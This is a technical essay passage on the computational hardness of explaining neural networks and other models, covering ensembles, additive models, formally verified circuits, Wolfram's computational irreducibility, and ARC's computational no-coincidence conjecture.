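For a linear model, questions about all possible inputs are harder to answer than questions about a single input. Savings can affect the decision only if some combination of the other answers gives a score just below the threshold. When there are many answers to combine and the weights are large, checking whether such a combination exists is a version of the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete.

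Many practical systems are *ensembles*, which combine the votes of several simpler models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when it is feasible to compute explanations for them. In the museum example, a tiny decision tree can check one corridor by testing for a guard at one end and, if there is none, at the other. If the ensemble outputs "yes" only when every tree does, finding the smallest change to an empty museum that produces a "yes" again means finding the smallest number of guards that covers every corridor. An ensemble can therefore be hard to explain even if each tree makes only two checks.

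Having few trees helps more than having small ones. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations, so a computer can check them all to find the smallest change. A hundred such trees could have 10^200 combinations.

Additive models avoid much of the difficulty. They compute a separate score from each input variable and add up the scores. In a neural additive model, a small network computes each score. If the inputs are all yes-or-no, each score has only two possible values, so the model is equivalent to a linear one and the same ranking works. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies complexity theory to additive models, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) is about explaining the neural kind with guarantees.

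With continuous inputs, ranking the features also requires finding the lowest score that each feature's small network can give. This is much easier for a network with one input than for one with hundreds. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a total score of at least 3, and an applicant scores 5 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for age. If the lowest possible scores are −1, −2 and 0, her income score could fall by 6, her debt score by 4 and her age score by 1. Her income score could fall furthest, so we fix her income first. Her total is then at least 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, so her income is a sufficient reason for the approval. Someone who needs such explanations can therefore choose a model that makes them easy to compute, though it may be less accurate.

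### Are trained networks worst cases?

All these hardness theorems are worst-case results, and their proofs use networks built from the museum puzzle and similar puzzles, not trained networks. Trained networks might have regularities that make the search easier. Many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice, and engineers routinely use *SAT solvers*, programs that solve one such problem, on cases with very many variables. Adolfi and colleagues point out that several of the circuit problems for known inputs can be translated into a form these solvers accept.

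They nonetheless defend worst-case analysis as the right starting point, because so little is known about the structure of trained networks. They also argue that experiments support it, since current methods often produce circuits that are inconsistent with each other, contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. This evidence is fairly weak, because bad circuits could result from a poor method rather than a hard problem. A better test would measure how the time needed to find the smallest circuit grows as trained networks get larger.

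Explanations may be easier to compute when they only have to cover realistic inputs, depending on how one specifies which inputs are realistic. In 2024, Amir, Bassan and Katz also studied explanations within the data distribution.

If the bank has a list of 10,000 past applications, it can quickly check whether a set of answers guarantees a rejection among them by going through the list. Finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard. For every approved applicant on the list, the set needs at least one answer on which that applicant differs from the rejected one. This is *hitting set*, another standard NP-complete problem.

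If a second network is used to restrict the inputs to realistic ones, the restriction can even make an easy problem hard. Suppose a linear model outputs "yes" if a museum has at least one guard. Adding one guard to an empty museum changes the output to "yes". But if the second network accepts only empty museums and fully watched ones, the smallest realistic change is the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor, which is hard to compute.

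*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) indicates that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have properties that no efficient algorithm can find.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how well exact methods work on trained networks. Their system finds circuits and proves that they match the network throughout a small region around the sample inputs, which contains infinitely many other inputs. To prove a match, it joins the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A formal verification program, or *verifier*, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The system starts with the whole network and tests the components one at a time, removing each one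 if the verifier can prove that the rest still matches.

They compared this with the same procedure using tests on the sample inputs instead of proofs. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), or steered a taxiing aircraft using images of the runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other networks. Each circuit had to match the network around three sample images. In the table, "reliable" means the circuit stayed within the tolerance everywhere in the region.

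| Network | Components | Tested circuits: average size, share reliable, time | Proven circuits: average size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8, 9.5%, 0.01 s | 6.8, 180 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6, 19.2%, 0.3 s | 15.8, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9, 27.6%, 0.1 s | 29.6, 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5, 46.5%, 0.2 s | 19.2, 2,971 s |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them were reliable. Most of the circuits that had passed ordinary tests were unreliable, even though the images in the region were only slightly altered. The same problem appeared when Hadad and colleagues varied the values that replaced the removed components. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean replacement values still matched the network.

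Each proof took about 50 minutes per circuit for a network with 72 filters, thousands of times longer than the tests. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models. Each guarantee also covers only inputs close to a few images, so it doesn't establish how the network recognises, say, trucks in general.

A circuit proven to match the network may still not be the smallest one that does. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, A and B, and six components. One component outputs B, two output A, two output "A xor B", and one always outputs 0. The network combines all six with XOR, and the pairs cancel, so the answer is B. A circuit with one A component and one "A xor B" component also gives B. A program that removes one component at a time can stop at this circuit because removing either part makes it fail, even though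 the B component alone gives the right answer.

To find out how far a circuit is from the smallest possible, researchers look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal makes the network fail. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every working circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. No working circuit can then be smaller than the smallest collection that has a member from every known blocking set. Finding this collection is the hitting set problem again, but modern solvers can often solve it.

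In tests on 50 MNIST images, some circuits from the step-by-step procedure matched this lower bound, so no smaller circuit could have worked. An exact answer was possible for a trained network of 31 neurons despite NP-hardness. However, the proof that adding components is harmless only works if any mixture of naturally occurring activations also occurs naturally. This isn't true when the activations fill a disc, as in Grant and colleagues' example.

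### Processes without shortcuts

Complexity theory has few results on how common hard cases are among systems that nobody designed to be hard. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that they are very common and include some systems with extremely simple rules. He calls such systems *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find their state after t steps with much less work than carrying out all t steps.

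His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

If the first row contains a single 1, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no obvious pattern. Rule 90 looks just as simple, with each new cell equal to "left XOR right", but it has a shortcut. After 2^k steps from a single 1, exactly two cells are 1, each 2^k places from the original 1, so anyone can write down the row after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps without calculating the rows before it.

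The evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible is mainly that people have searched for a shortcut for decades without finding one. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth value of the middle cell always takes at least about n steps. The evidence that irreducible processes exist at all is firmer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time, so some long computations can't be greatly shortened. Their theorem doesn't establish whether Rule 30 or a trained network performs such a computation.

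Irreducibility limits exact prediction, but a less detailed prediction may still be easy. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of cellular automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks follow. They found such rules even for an automaton that can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible in its details.

Irreducibility matters little for one pass through a neural network, because running the network is already quick. It could matter more when a language model writes a long text, since each word depends on all the words before it. There may be no way to predict the thousandth word except by generating the first 999. Even then, researchers could still explain how the model chooses each word.

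### Unlikely properties and their explanations

A conjecture from 2023 gives more reason for hope, though it concerns unlikely properties rather than exact predictions. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC, which works on the theory of AI safety, wanted a version of this idea precise enough to be true or false.

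ARC's version is about *reversible circuits*, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, so one would expect about a thousand matches. If the outputs were independent, the chance of no match would be about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

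The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checking program that receives a circuit and a text, with these two properties:

- For every circuit with the unlikely property, some text of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no such text does.

The text is meant to explain the circuit by pointing out the structure that makes it unusual. The 99% figure allows some mistakes. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. According to *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms under a plausible extra assumption.

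The principle doesn't require a reason for every curious fact. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify, each with a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 of them, so about 10 should be true by chance.

Even if the conjecture is true, people might not understand the explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use explanations in calculations, such as estimating how likely a rare failure is, and explicitly doesn't look for ones that people can understand. The conjecture is also only that an explanation exists and is quick to check, so finding it could still take an impractical amount of time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's plan to make explanations easier to find by recording structure as training adds it to a network.

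The evidence so far is thin. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports experiments in which small circuits with the property had a structure that made it obvious why they had it, but small circuits are the easiest cases. ARC suspects that the conjecture cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

It is easy to prove the weaker statement that an unlikely property always allows a shorter description of a circuit. If only one circuit in a million has some property, a list of those circuits is a million times shorter than a list of all circuits, so a circuit's position in the shorter list takes about 20 fewer bits to write down. But recovering the circuit from its position could mean checking every circuit on the full list, so this description is useless as a quick explanation.

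Dunbar and Aaronson have taken a first step towards a version for neural networks. They studied when very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, since this independence makes a coincidence surprising. They found that it occurs if the network's non-linear function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only with about 0.4 subtracted from its output. With plain ReLU, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer.

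For networks with nearly independent outputs, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a different unlikely property: no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. With 10 outputs, a given input makes them all negative with probability 1/1,024. If the set has 10,240 inputs, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 22,000. Dunbar and Aaronson don't prove the conjecture for these networks, but they argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That last step is uncertain because training makes a network's weights far from random.

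The two conjectures are compatible. The middle column of Rule 30 looks like a series of coin flips, so it contains no coincidence to explain, even if nobody can predict it without running the rule. A trained network makes far fewer errors than almost any network with random weights, and ARC expects that to have an explanation. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and it calls continued failure to find good toy examples "a huge red flag".
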